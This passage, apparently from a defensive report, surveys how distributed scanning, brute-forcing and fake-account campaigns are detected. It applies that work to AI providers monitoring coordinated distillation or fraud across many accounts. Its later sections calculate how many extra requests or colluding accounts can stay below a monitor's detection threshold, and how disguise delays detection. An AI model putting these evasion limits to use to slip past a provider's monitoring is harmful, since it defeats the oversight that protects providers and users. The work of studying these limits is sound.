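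Campaigns with more sources were easier to find in the 2009 tests, even though operators spread scans over many sources to hide them. Even when 100 sources shared a tenth of the network, each had about 65 addresses, enough for an ordinary detector to recognise it as a scanner. If a campaign is spread so thinly that this first detector misses its sources, the search has nothing to combine. Gates suggested including every source that had tried even one unavailable service. That would keep the sources of thinly spread campaigns in the search, but it would also add many unrelated sources, and according to her formula, recall falls as the number of unrelated sources grows.

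The false-alarm rate averaged only 0.7% of unrelated scans, but that still produced an average of 0.95 false campaigns per test. Over the 87 tests, the detector reported about 83 false campaigns and 61 real ones. A defender who investigated every report would have found that more than half were false, even though every test contained a real campaign.

Some of these errors resemble the four strangers in the example. In one of the thesis's tests, on a network of 256 addresses, the detector correctly grouped sixteen sources but added seven strangers. Each stranger had scanned the whole network on a different port. Their lists of addresses matched, so the rule for merging ports joined them to the campaign. In another test, the detector combined 66 unrelated scans of the web server port into a campaign that had no real members.

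### Do the sources sit close together?

Some earlier methods avoided a search by limiting which sources could belong to the same campaign. Robertson and colleagues (2003) assumed that a campaign's sources have neighbouring addresses, for example within one subnet of 256 addresses. Their method catches someone who reconnects to the same internet provider to get new addresses but, as Gates objected, misses an operator who has taken over machines on different networks.

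Acikkollu (2024), in *Detecting Collaborative ZMap Scans*, tested a version of the set-covering search on data from the Delft telescope without restricting the sources' addresses. The search allowed no overlap between sources' targets, because machines that share a ZMap scan never probe the same address twice. Nearly all the sources in each group belonged to the same internet company, but they were often in different subnets. The security company Rapid7 scanned from 359 addresses in five separate ranges, and a rule based on subnets would have split these into five campaigns.

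Kollert (2024), in *An Investigation into Collaborative Scanners*, compared the two restrictions on the same telescope's data. Searching by network operator found every campaign that searching by subnet found, and many more. This suggests that a shared network operator is a better guide than a shared subnet, but the evidence comes only from traffic with ZMap's old mark. People who hide their scanning tools may also be more careful to spread their machines across several network operators.

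### Campaigns whose targets overlap

The assumption that operators avoid overlap also has exceptions. Pletinckx, Ghiëtte and Doerr, in *Classification of Distributed Strategies for Port Scan Reconnaissance*, examined a month of Delft telescope traffic from 2015 and found four neighbouring sources that probed 48 ports. Any two of them had almost 90% of their probed addresses in common, far more than the 20% in Gates's tests. The sources appeared to follow a common timetable, because the group returned to each port at a constant interval, even though the next probe might come from a different source. The operator seems to have divided the work by turns rather than by address.

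A second group, with three sources and 24 ports, matched the pattern that the set-covering search looks for. Each source had its own ports, and none repeated another's targets. A third group came from several address blocks, and all its sources scanned the same fixed list of addresses in order. Their shared header values and simultaneous bursts suggested coordination, but a test for overlap would have separated them. Pletinckx and colleagues first looked for sources that sent similar amounts of traffic, but many of the matches were coincidences.

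Overlap in targets can also mislead a defender who uses it to check groups formed in another way. In *Detecting Collaborative Scanners based on Shared Behavioral Features*, Vișoiu (2024) first clustered sources by behaviour, then split the clusters into subgroups whose members shared no targets. One cluster contained six similar machines in Hong Kong and one in Tokyo that behaved differently and probably did not belong. The split grouped the Tokyo machine with two from Hong Kong but could not join the other four. Those four may have had a reason to visit the same addresses, such as trying different passwords, although Vișoiu could not confirm this.

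Another cluster included four machines in two Chinese subnets. The two machines in each subnet scanned overlapping targets, but the targets of each machine complemented those of either machine in the other subnet. Grouping the machines by overlap gives two campaigns of two machines each. Vișoiu thought it more likely that one operator had assigned part of the internet to each subnet and run the scan more than once. A defender who analyses several runs together mistakes repeated scans for overlap, so the length of the period searched matters. Acikkollu searched periods ranging from one hour to a whole day and found groups that a single daily search had missed.

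### Pieces that fit in thousands of ways

Searching over periods of different lengths created a problem of its own, because the same sources appeared in more than one group. For scans of the web port in February 2024, Acikkollu found 8,527 groups that each covered the whole telescope without overlap, but together they contained only 464 different sources.

There were so many groups because many sources had probed exactly the same part of the telescope and could replace one another. In one case, three sources covered 39,473, 11,998 and 10,496 addresses, which add up to all 61,967 in use. At least two other sources covered the same 10,496 addresses, and each completed the group equally well. If ten sources covered each of the three parts, there would be 1,000 perfect groups, and it would be impossible to tell from the targets alone which were real. Acikkollu found no way to separate the real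 groups from the mixtures.

This is partly because the telescope consists of three separate address ranges. A source scanning a large section of the internet may cover one range completely and miss the others. Unrelated scanners that divide the internet at the same natural boundaries then produce interchangeable pieces, like the neat blocks in the sixteen-address example.

Kollert interpreted what appears to be the same pattern differently. In each of more than 3,000 scans from rented DigitalOcean servers, one source covered 39,476 addresses, another 11,998 and a third the rest. No set of three sources scanned together twice, but Kollert attributed all the scans to one group because they divided the telescope in the same way and used the same hosting company. The scans could come from one operator who keeps changing servers. But if the telescope's layout causes the division, the repeated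 sizes are weak evidence of a common operator.

### Checking results without knowing the true campaigns

Gates could calculate recall because she had created the campaigns herself. Researchers who study real traffic have no list of true campaigns, because "only the attacker knows for sure" (Chiu, 2024, *Correlation of Massively Distributed Scanners*). An analyst can inspect the groups a detector reports to estimate how many are wrong, but nobody can inspect the millions of remaining sources for campaigns the detector missed. Researchers have therefore used several partial checks.

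Running real scanning programs on an isolated network, as Gates did, shows how a detector's performance changes with coverage, the number of sources and other conditions, but not how often real campaigns meet those conditions. DScan and NSAT also divide targets without overlap unless someone modifies them, which suits a detector that looks for scans with little overlap. The background scans came from live networks and may have contained unknown campaigns. If the detector found one, the test would count it as a false alarm.

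Researchers can also test a search by inserting invented campaigns into real data. Acikkollu divided the telescope's addresses at random among 2 to 256 invented sources and repeated this for different days, ports and periods. The search found 260 of the 288 inserted groups (90%) and did not mix their members with real sources, so it can usually find a perfect fit among thousands of other scans. But every inserted group fitted perfectly by design, so the test does not measure how many real campaigns the search would catch or how many of its 8,527 groups were real.

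A person inspecting scans by hand can use details that a program ignores. Kollert required the sources in a scan to probe the same port on the same day, together cover almost the whole telescope, belong to one network operator and follow a clear pattern in time. He found 7,662 such scans and sorted them into 41 groups. In one group, 37 addresses at a Mongolian internet company always scanned simultaneously, and each covered one thirty-seventh of the telescope. Such a case is convincing, but Kollert acknowledged that another researcher might see different patterns and group the scans differently. Hand inspection also gives no estimate of recall.

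Researchers can also check groups against a trait that was not used to form them, as Koertshuis did. Chiu grouped sources by the ports they probed and the days they were active over a year, then checked whether other characteristics supported the groupings. Agreement makes coincidence less likely but does not prove that the sources in a group share an operator.

The best confirmation comes from operators who identify themselves. When Kollert entered addresses from the most active group into a web browser, he found pages from the Shadowserver Foundation, a security organisation, explaining the scans. Such groups are real examples with a known operator, but they probably do not represent campaigns whose operators try to hide, because an organisation that publishes its addresses has little reason to disguise how it divides the work.

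### A finite, numbered set of targets

The set-covering search depends on a network's targets forming a finite, numbered list. To calculate coverage, a defender has to know how many targets exist. To find gaps, the defender needs an order in which some targets lie between others. To measure overlap, the defender must be able to tell whether two sources probed the same target, which is simple when each target is an address and a port.

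Even the list of a telescope's addresses takes some work to establish. Kollert reports that the number of addresses receiving packets at Delft was normally about 61,000 a day in February 2024, but briefly reached 172,111 on one day. Acikkollu counted 174,669 different addresses over the month and discarded those with fewer than 1,000 ZMap probes, which left 62,242. Without this filter, sources that had divided the real telescope perfectly among themselves would have appeared to cover only about a third of it.

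## Linking login attempts and fake accounts

Login servers and social networks, unlike network telescopes, mostly serve legitimate users, so their operators face a problem closer to an AI provider's. They also have better records than telescope operators do, including usernames, login results, and the pages or people each account interacted with.

Each source may still do very little. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes an attack on SSH, a service for logging in to a computer remotely. Machines tried usernames in alphabetical order, starting at "aaa", with almost perfect coordination. One server received 216 attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses, and never more than 20 in an hour. Programs that block an address after several failed logins would have had few addresses to block.

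### Detecting an attack from a whole site's failures

Gates's search could combine only sources that another detector had already recognised as scanners. Javed and Paxson (2013) avoided this in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing* by first checking whether a site as a whole was under attack, and then identifying which machines took part. They used eight years of SSH records from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had 4,364 valid users and 2,243 servers. They removed 7,476 machines that were easy to catch individually because each had at least 20 failed logins and no successful ones on one server within an hour. That left about 500 password logins a day.

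Legitimate users also mistype their passwords. Javed and Paxson divided the logins into blocks of 100 and found that a normal block contained about seven failures. Their detector keeps a running score:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. After each block, the detector adds the number of failures minus 12, which is the usual seven plus a margin of five.
3. If the score falls below zero, the detector resets it to zero.
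4. If the score rises above 20, the detector raises an alarm.

A normal block lowers the score by five, so the score usually stays near zero. If an attack adds ten failures to every block, the score rises by five each time and passes 20 after the fifth block, or about one day. By then the attackers have made about 50 guesses. The score is the same whether those guesses came from five machines or fifty.

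A lower alarm level detects attacks faster but raises more false alarms. In Javed and Paxson's statistical model, a level of 10 detects such an attack after three blocks and gives a false alarm about once a month. A level of 20 gives one false alarm in 3,720 blocks. The paper equates this with two a year, but at five blocks a day that is one every two years, or about four in the whole period. On records cleaned of attacks, the detector raised 12 false alarms, so ordinary failures seem to cluster more often than the model predicts.

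An alarm does not show who is responsible, so Javed and Paxson first checked whether it would still have gone off without the machine that had the most failed logins. In about three quarters of cases it would not, and they discarded those as the work of a single machine. Next they excluded any pairing of machine and username that had logged in before, along with usernames one character away from a name that had worked from the same machine. Finally, they looked by hand for remaining machines that had tried the same servers or usernames.

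Nine of the 99 remaining alarms were false. In 62 of the 90 real cases, the machines had tried a common set of servers, and in 25 they had all tried the username "root". Sharing targets is the opposite of the pattern Gates looked for. Password guessers can target the same server without repeating each other's work because they can each try different passwords.

Javed and Paxson merged the 90 cases into 35 campaigns involving 9,306 attacking machines. They found only 37 harmless machines that the method had wrongly included. However, they generally counted a machine as an attacker if none of its logins succeeded, then or later, so a legitimate user who gave up would have counted as a correct detection. They could not calculate recall because they had no list of true campaigns.

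In one campaign, 88 machines tried six usernames that all existed at the laboratory, with each machine making about nine attempts an hour. Another campaign broke in, apparently without the laboratory noticing. But Javed and Paxson acknowledge that a detector following each machine across all the laboratory's servers could have caught a large fraction of the 35 campaigns. They name only three that it would have missed.

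For an AI provider, the nearest equivalent of a failed login is a refused request. Repeated attempts to get past a model's protections would raise the number of refusals, but the invoice fraud would not, because the model would answer all sixty requests. The laboratory's detector looked for ten extra failures per hundred logins. At a provider with 100 million requests a day, the same proportion would be ten million extra refusals. Counting refusals separately for narrow categories of request would reveal smaller campaigns, but each category would add false alarms.

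### Comparing what accounts do and when

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that ran at Facebook and Instagram and linked accounts that repeatedly did the same thing at about the same time. For example, one group of 450 Facebook accounts advertised diet pills by uploading photos from a few shared network addresses over a week. Uploads by 450 ordinary accounts were scattered over time and came from many more addresses.

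Cao and colleagues attribute such patterns to constraints on attackers, who have a limited number of machines and whose customers often want a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline. SynchroTrap therefore reduces each action to an account, a time and an object. The object can be something the attacker has to reuse, such as a network address, or something the attacker wants to promote, such as a Facebook page.

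Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions, counting each matched pair once. If one account uploads ten photos from an address, another uploads eight from the same address, and there are six matched pairs, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 − 6), or 50%.

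SynchroTrap connects every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a threshold and treats each connected set as a cluster. An account can join a cluster through a connection to just one member, even if it resembles none of the others. To limit mistakes, Facebook discarded clusters with fewer than 200 accounts, because almost all accounts in larger clusters turned out to be malicious. This rule would also discard a twenty-account campaign like the invoice fraud.

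Facebook had more than 600 million daily users, far too many to compare every pair, so SynchroTrap compares only accounts that share an object, such as an IP address. That can still be too many, since more than 100,000 people may use one address in a day, which gives about five billion pairs. The system therefore splits the actions into short, overlapping periods and compares accounts within each. It stores the daily match counts and adds them up over a week. On 200 machines, the daily comparison took a few hours and the weekly total took about fifteen hours.

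Facebook's security staff inspected random samples of the accounts that SynchroTrap flagged in August 2013. Precision in the table is the share of sampled accounts they confirmed as malicious.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following Instagram users | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing Facebook apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
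| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

For likes, follows and logins, Facebook could compare the results with its existing detectors, which had missed more than 70% of the accounts in each case. Precision doesn't measure how many campaigns SynchroTrap itself missed. If the samples were representative, the system wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts in a month, even with 99% precision.

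Cao and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one object without detection, however many the attacker owned. The limit is the number of ways to choose half the time windows in the detection period. With their example values of one-hour windows and a one-week period, it is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to be of practical use. SynchroTrap's success depended instead on attackers' deadlines and costs.

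### When attackers reuse accounts, and when they need not

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) had earlier searched Facebook for groups of accounts that liked the same pages at around the same time. Its method handles only actions that an account can take once per object, but it puts a more useful limit on attackers. Suppose the detector flags any twenty accounts that like the same five pages, with all the likes for each page falling within one week. A thousand accounts that already meet this condition for four pages can then add at most nineteen likes a week to a fifth without being flagged. Beutel and colleagues call this multi-user rate limiting.

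The limit works only if attackers have to reuse accounts, and they can also buy new ones. Beutel and colleagues thought attackers had to reuse accounts because Facebook made fake ones hard to create and real ones hard to steal. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) identified 38,253 accounts for sale on eleven marketplaces, worth more than $64 million. The average was about $1,700, perhaps so high because many accounts came with an established audience. An account for an AI model needs no audience, so it could be much cheaper.

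SynchroTrap's similarity measure also stops being useful when an operator abandons each account after one use, as in the ScopeCreep case, because two accounts with one action each have a similarity of either 0 or 100%. If the object were the requested capability, two strangers who each sent one request for a German translation within the same hour would match perfectly. A payment card would be a much better object for such accounts, if the operator reused one.

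The accounts in a cluster may also belong to victims. Beutel and colleagues investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters and found deceit behind all of them, but only five consisted of fake accounts. In 13, malicious browser extensions had used real users' accounts to like Facebook pages. Fewer than 29% of the reviewed accounts that SynchroTrap caught installing apps were fake. Facebook asked suspicious users to pass a test such as a CAPTCHA and cancelled the actions that matched those of the rest of the cluster, rather than closing every account. Between 5% and 15% of the detected accounts were caught again, some because the attacker or the owner had passed the test.

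### What client software reveals about an account

The client software behind an account, such as a browser, leaves traces much as scanning tools do in packet headers. The operator of a service can record several kinds of fingerprint:

- **Connection settings.** At the start of an encrypted connection, the client lists the encryption methods and options it supports. The list and its order usually depend on the software library that handles the connection.
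- **Device details.** A browser can reveal its version, language, time zone and screen size. A website can also store a cookie, a small piece of data that lets it recognise the same browser later.
- **Software library.** A program that uses an API often names its library and version in a header called the user agent, although the sender can change this text.

Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr (2019), in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, expected people who spread password guessing over many machines to reuse the same software on all of them, because this is simpler and cheaper. Identifying the software could then help link the machines. The same reasoning applies to an operator with many AI accounts. As with ZMap's mark, though, a match is weak evidence of a shared operator if many people use the software.

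Suppose a provider has ten million accounts and three million of them use its official library with default settings. If a suspicious account uses those defaults too, an unrelated account has a 30% chance of matching it. If only fifty accounts share an unusual combination of settings, the chance is 1 in 200,000. Matches on several defaults are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the library version may determine both the user agent and the connection settings. In that case, a match on both is little better than a match on one.

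Other account details can be just as common. The accounts that SynchroTrap caught were mostly registered with large email services such as Yahoo, Hotmail and Gmail, and Cao and colleagues concluded that the email domain alone was not a reliable sign of a malicious account. They used client fingerprints mainly after they had found a cluster. They could extract addresses, user agents and cookies from its activity log and use them to recognise the attacker's machines more quickly next time. A provider that finds the cluster first can check how many accounts outside it share a fingerprint before relying on that fingerprint.

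### Legitimate groups that act together

The main objection to linking accounts by their behaviour is that unconnected or legitimate accounts can also behave similarly, which is called benign coordination. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested how well a program could distinguish benign coordination from organised deception. They compared ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states with members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of users.

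For each group, they recorded which accounts retweeted one another. They also recorded which accounts posted the same text, hashtag or link, mentioned the same user, or retweeted the same accounts within one minute. From these six networks they calculated 42 measures, such as the number of connected accounts. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify each group's activity as a campaign or legitimate. The table shows results for activity added up over a week.

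| Test | Share of campaigns in the test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns the program had trained on | 1 in 4 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| New campaigns, after training on five others | 1 in 3 | 60.2% | 87.7% |
| New campaigns, after training on two others | 1 in 9 | 28.3% | 71.5% |

Recall here is the share of campaign activity that the program recognised. Precision falls between the last two rows mainly because the share of campaigns is smaller. Both rows imply that the program flagged roughly a quarter of the tests on legitimate groups. If only one group in a hundred were a campaign, about 3% of the alarms would be correct, even with the recall in the second row. The program also received groups that Vargas and colleagues had already assembled, whereas a provider would first have to find them.

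Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the program most often mistook a legitimate group for a campaign. The errors on three of those days had an obvious cause, because politicians were all reacting to the same event (the State of the Union address, the declaration of a national emergency, or Remembrance Sunday). The other seven days had relatively little coordinated activity, and the researchers found no event to explain the errors. Ignoring activity around major news would therefore remove only some of the false alarms.

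It would also hide campaigns. According to the survey *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025), coordinated accounts in political or toxic discussions tend to become active in bursts during major events. Ordinary users can also act at the same time without planning to, which *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) calls organic synchronization. Khilar (2026) notes in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* that chatbot users do this too, for instance when students share a homework deadline.

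SynchroTrap's much higher precision is consistent with these results. SynchroTrap required repeated matches on the same object and reported only large clusters, and ordinary users rarely like the same series of pages at the same times. Vargas and colleagues deliberately chose groups with shared interests, and members of Congress and Parliament often had staff who posted for them. A provider whose business customers run the same scripts from several accounts would also have many groups of legitimate accounts that act alike.

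Detecting coordination also does not show whether it is deceptive or harmful. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats these as separate properties. Activists may coordinate openly under their own names, and one person with a single fake account can deceive others without coordinating with anyone. The paper reports that researchers have detected coordination well but have had only limited success in telling authentic from inauthentic coordination, or harmless from harmful.

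## How much evidence a few requests can give

Ordinary users can act alike, so a provider has to judge whether a resemblance between accounts reflects a campaign or a coincidence. A single request usually changes the odds of a campaign only a little. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how many requests the provider can combine and whether it knows which accounts to group together.

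### Adding up evidence from one source

*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) introduced Threshold Random Walk, a test applied to one source at a time. Scanners don't know which machines offer a service, so most of their connection attempts fail, while ordinary visitors mostly contact servers that exist. The test uses assumed success rates of 80% for an ordinary source and 20% for a scanner, based on records from two research laboratories.

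The test keeps a likelihood ratio for each source. This is the probability of the observed outcomes if the source is a scanner, divided by their probability if it is ordinary. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a success multiplies it by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. If the outcomes are independent, a source with f failures and s successes has a ratio of 4^(f − s).

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out in the 1940s when to stop collecting such evidence. Jung and colleagues wanted to catch at least 99% of scanners and flag at most 1% of ordinary sources. The test therefore flags a source when the ratio reaches 0.99/0.01, or 99, clears it when the ratio falls to 1/99, and otherwise waits for another attempt. A scanner is at least 99 times as likely as an ordinary source to produce any series of outcomes that ends at 99 or more, so the test can flag at most 1/99 of ordinary sources,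 about 1.01%.

Three failures in a row give a ratio of 64, and four give 256, which is above the threshold of 99. Each success cancels one failure. Jung and colleagues calculate that the test needs 5.4 attempts on average to flag a scanner. Their formula assumes the ratio stops exactly at 99, but it jumps from 64 to 256. Allowing for the jump raises the average to 6.6.

On one day's connections to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the test was faster than either figure because real scanners' connections failed almost every time. It caught all 122 scanners that the laboratory's existing detector had found, after about four addresses each, compared with about 21 for that detector. It also flagged 33 of 2,811 presumably ordinary sources, and 29 of those 33 were web crawlers or proxies (servers that forward other people's traffic). The paper acknowledges that the labels are not fully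 independent of the test, because the researchers had also used failed connections to decide which other sources were probably scanners.

### Sources that stop early

A source that sends two probes can reach a ratio of at most 16, which is too low for the test to flag it. A defender could lower the threshold to 16, but the test would then wrongly flag ordinary sources that fail twice in a row, which happens 4% of the time.

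Jung and colleagues reported results only for sources that had contacted at least four addresses. At the Berkeley laboratory, they had labelled 54,921 sources as suspect because most of the addresses each source tried did not accept a connection. Only 692 of these sources had contacted four or more addresses, so the results exclude almost 99% of the suspects. Many of the excluded sources were probably harmless, since one failed connection was enough for the label, but the test cannot identify which ones.

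The invoice fraud has the same problem. Suppose each request is of a kind 1.3 times as common in fraud as in honest bookkeeping. The three requests from one account give a likelihood ratio of 1.3³, or about 2.2, which is very weak evidence. All sixty requests give 1.3⁶⁰, or almost seven million, but a provider can combine them only if it already knows which twenty accounts they came from.

Jung and colleagues thought their test would be difficult to adapt to a group of sources that each probe only a couple of addresses. They suggested combining sources whose ratios had risen partway to the threshold, but did not test the idea.

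### When colluding accounts are rare

A likelihood ratio multiplies the odds before the test. Among the Berkeley sources that contacted at least four addresses, scanners and other hostile sources outnumbered ordinary ones by about 5 to 1. A likelihood ratio of 99 raises those odds to about 500 to 1, so nearly every alarm is correct.

Colluding accounts are likely to be much rarer. If 50 of a provider's 100,000 accounts collude, the initial odds are about 1 to 2,000. A test that catches 90% of colluding accounts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has these results:

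| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding | 50 | 45 |
| Harmless | 99,950 | about 1,000 |

Only about 4% of the flagged accounts are colluding. To raise that share to half at the same recall, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than 0.045% of harmless accounts.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for computer break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every affected record and wrongly flagged about one harmless record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms.

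A little more evidence can make up for rarity. Threshold Random Walk would need six more failures than successes, instead of four, to turn odds of 1 to 2,000 into even odds, since 4⁶ is 4,096. The two extra observations are easy to get from a source that keeps probing, but not from an account that stops after three requests.

### Pooling accounts without knowing which belong together

There are about 4 × 10⁸¹ ways to choose twenty accounts from 100,000. A likelihood ratio of seven million for one of these groups is weak evidence, because a vast number of harmless groups will score higher by chance. The evidence from sixty requests would outweigh the number of possible groups only if each request were about 23 times as common in fraud as in honest work. The three requests from a single account would then give a ratio of about 12,000, so the provider could find each account without pooling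 requests across accounts.

Less evidence is needed if other records narrow down the possible groups. Suppose payment details sort the 100,000 accounts into 5,000 groups of twenty. The evidence then has to outweigh only 5,000 possibilities, and requests that are 1.15 times as common in fraud would be enough.

Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010) studied this effect in general in *On combinatorial testing problems*. Applied here, their model gives each of n accounts a score. Harmless accounts' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of K colluding accounts average higher. The table shows roughly how large that difference has to be for a defender to notice that a campaign exists. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

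| What the defender knows or does | Difference needed | With n = 100,000 and K = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows exactly which accounts to check | 1/√K | 0.14 |
| Knows that the campaign is one of N separate groups | √(ln N / K) | 0.39 for 2,000 groups |
| Knows only that any K accounts may collude | √ln(n/K²), if K² is much smaller than n | 1.9 |
| Averages the scores of all accounts | √n / K | 6.3 |

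A defender who can sort the accounts into 2,000 candidate groups needs less than three times the difference that full knowledge would require, while a defender without groups needs about fourteen times as much. Averaging all accounts is the worst option here, because the random variation of 99,950 harmless scores hides the campaign.

The third row requires a better method than averaging. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyses a method that counts how many scores exceed a threshold and compares the count with what chance would produce. It repeats this at many thresholds and keeps the result furthest above chance. In the example above, about 1,000 accounts are flagged by chance, give or take 31. The 45 colluding accounts add only about 1.4 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. If the scores follow bell curves, a stricter threshold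 that flags 0.1% of harmless accounts would still catch about 70% of the colluding ones. About 100 accounts would then be flagged by chance, give or take 10, and the colluding accounts would add 35, or 3.5 standard deviations.

The provider would have good evidence that a campaign exists but could not tell which accounts to close, because about 100 of the 135 flagged accounts are harmless. Donoho and Jin also describe a detection boundary below which every method fails as the number of accounts grows. For 50 accounts among 100,000, the boundary is 1.9 standard deviations by their formula, as in the table.

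Limited computing time raises the signal strength needed even further. Khilar studies what a provider can learn about distillation from requests alone, including when the evidence lies in how accounts vary together. Leaving out constants again, a search through every group of 50 among 100,000 accounts would need a signal about 29 times as strong as if the provider already knew which accounts to test, and no computer could carry out that search. A fast method that looks for the dominant pattern across all accounts needs a signal about 316 times as strong as if those accounts were known.

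### Harmless groups that behave like the campaign

Even a perfect search cannot distinguish a campaign from a harmless group that behaves identically. Khilar derives a limit on detection from this. Let π be the probability that such a group appears in a given week, and α the share of harmless weeks in which the detector is allowed to raise an alarm. The detector can catch the campaign in at most α/π of the weeks when the campaign is active.

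Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 weeks without a campaign, a school class happens to behave exactly as the campaign would. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can raise ten alarms in those 1,000 weeks. At best, all ten fall in the 200 weeks with the class, so the detector raises an alarm in 5% of those weeks. Weeks with the campaign look the same as weeks with the class, so the detector can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time, which is the 0.01/0.2 that the formula gives.

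The limit applies to any test of the requests, however capable the model that reads them. It disappears when harmless lookalikes are rarer than the false alarms a provider will accept, because α/π is then at least 1. A provider can also avoid the limit by using another kind of record, such as payment details, in which the lookalikes differ from the campaign.

Relays are the most worrying case, because they forward real customers' requests. If their accounts send the same mixture of requests as ordinary accounts, no monitor that uses only requests can tell them apart. Khilar did not test whether the mixtures match. An account that mixes many customers' conversations might jump between subjects more than one person would, which a monitor could detect.

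### Weak evidence over many weeks

If a campaign differs slightly from harmless traffic and keeps doing so, the evidence grows every week. Khilar applies Wald's theory to the scores that a detector gives to whole weeks. Let D be the average amount that one week of the campaign adds to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The ratio has to reach about 1/α, so the best test needs on average about

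ln(1/α) / D weeks.

Threshold Random Walk follows the same rule, with probes in place of weeks. Each probe from a scanner adds 0.6 × ln 4, or 0.83, on average. With α at 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so the test needs about 4.6/0.83, or 5.5, probes on average, close to the 5.4 that Jung and colleagues calculated.

Consider a detector that raises an alarm in 1% of harmless weeks and 20% of campaign weeks. It misses the campaign in most weeks, but D is 0.43, so the evidence is sufficient after about eleven weeks. If disguise lowers the alarm rate in campaign weeks to 10%, D falls to 0.14 and detection takes about 32 weeks. Disguise can therefore delay detection for longer than many campaigns last, even if it doesn't prevent detection.

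The provider has to combine evidence across weeks in a way that limits false alarms. If it acts on the first weekly alarm, a 1% false-alarm rate per week becomes an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in twelve weeks. Khilar describes a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit. The test keeps a running product, which it multiplies each week by a value based on how unusual that week's traffic is compared with past traffic. With 320 past samples, that value can be at most 9.4, so the product takes at least three weeks to reach 100, even if the campaign is obvious.

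Evidence from the combined traffic keeps accumulating even if the operator replaces the accounts every week, but a small campaign barely changes the total. The same is true of Javed and Paxson's count of failed logins across a whole site.

### How many extra requests can stay hidden

A distiller sends requests on a particular subject, such as mathematics, but ordinary users send some of those too. Khilar asks how many more a campaign could send without being detected. The calculation assumes that the campaign matches ordinary traffic in every other respect, which is the hardest case for the defender, but it also assumes an ideal monitor that knows which accounts to watch.

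Let n be the number of requests from those accounts, and p the share of ordinary requests on the subject. The campaign can add about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

requests on the subject before the monitor has enough evidence. In Khilar's example, the accounts send 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks, which makes 19,680 in total, and p is 1.48%. Ordinary users who sent that many requests would include about 291 on the subject. With α at 1%, the formula allows about 51 more.

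The square root arises because the number of requests on the subject varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)n), or about 17 in the example. The 51 extra requests are three standard deviations, about as much as chance could plausibly explain. If the accounts send four times as many requests, the standard deviation only doubles, so the campaign can hide about 103 extra requests instead of 51, and the hidden share of the traffic falls from 0.26% to 0.13%. A large distillation campaign therefore cannot stay hidden from an ideal monitor just by sending more ordinary requests.

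Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved the same law for secret radio messages in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*. A sender who uses a noisy channel n times can hide a number of bits proportional to √n from a listener. A sender who tries to hide more either gets caught or can't get the message through reliably. According to *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015), this law resembles one for messages hidden in files because of the mathematics of hypothesis testing. To reach the full √n in Bash and colleagues' proof, the sender must also know a lower bound on the listener's noise. Similarly, a distiller would have to know what ordinary users ask, which the provider can measure much better.

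When the monitor does not know which accounts collude, Khilar counts accounts instead of requests. Suppose each colluding account poses as a type of user that makes up a share q of all A accounts, and the monitor can recognise every account's type. Over w weeks, the campaign can hide about

√(2Aq × ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q)))

accounts. Khilar's example has 100,000 accounts and a type that makes up 0.25% of them. Over twelve weeks, about 14 colluding accounts could hide among the 250 harmless ones.

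The limit is low because that type of user is rare. If 20% of accounts belonged to people who write business letters, about 139 colluding accounts could go undetected among them for twelve weeks, many more than the twenty in the invoice fraud. Counting accounts by type therefore works for unusual subjects but not for common office tasks.

### When the assumptions fail

These results assume that observations are independent, but real requests often are not. A student who sends the same refused question four times provides one piece of evidence, but a test that counts four refusals would multiply the ratio four times. Jung and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only a source's first attempt to reach each address. They also describe the opposite failure, in which a scanner's successes and failures alternate exactly and the ratio never reaches either threshold.

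Dependence between accounts is a bigger problem, because small correlations add up over a large population. In the example with 100,000 accounts, chance flagged 100 of them, with a standard deviation of 10. If the flags on any two accounts have a correlation of 0.001, perhaps because of a shared news event, the standard deviation rises to about 100. The 35 colluding accounts that stood out before are then too few to distinguish from chance variation.

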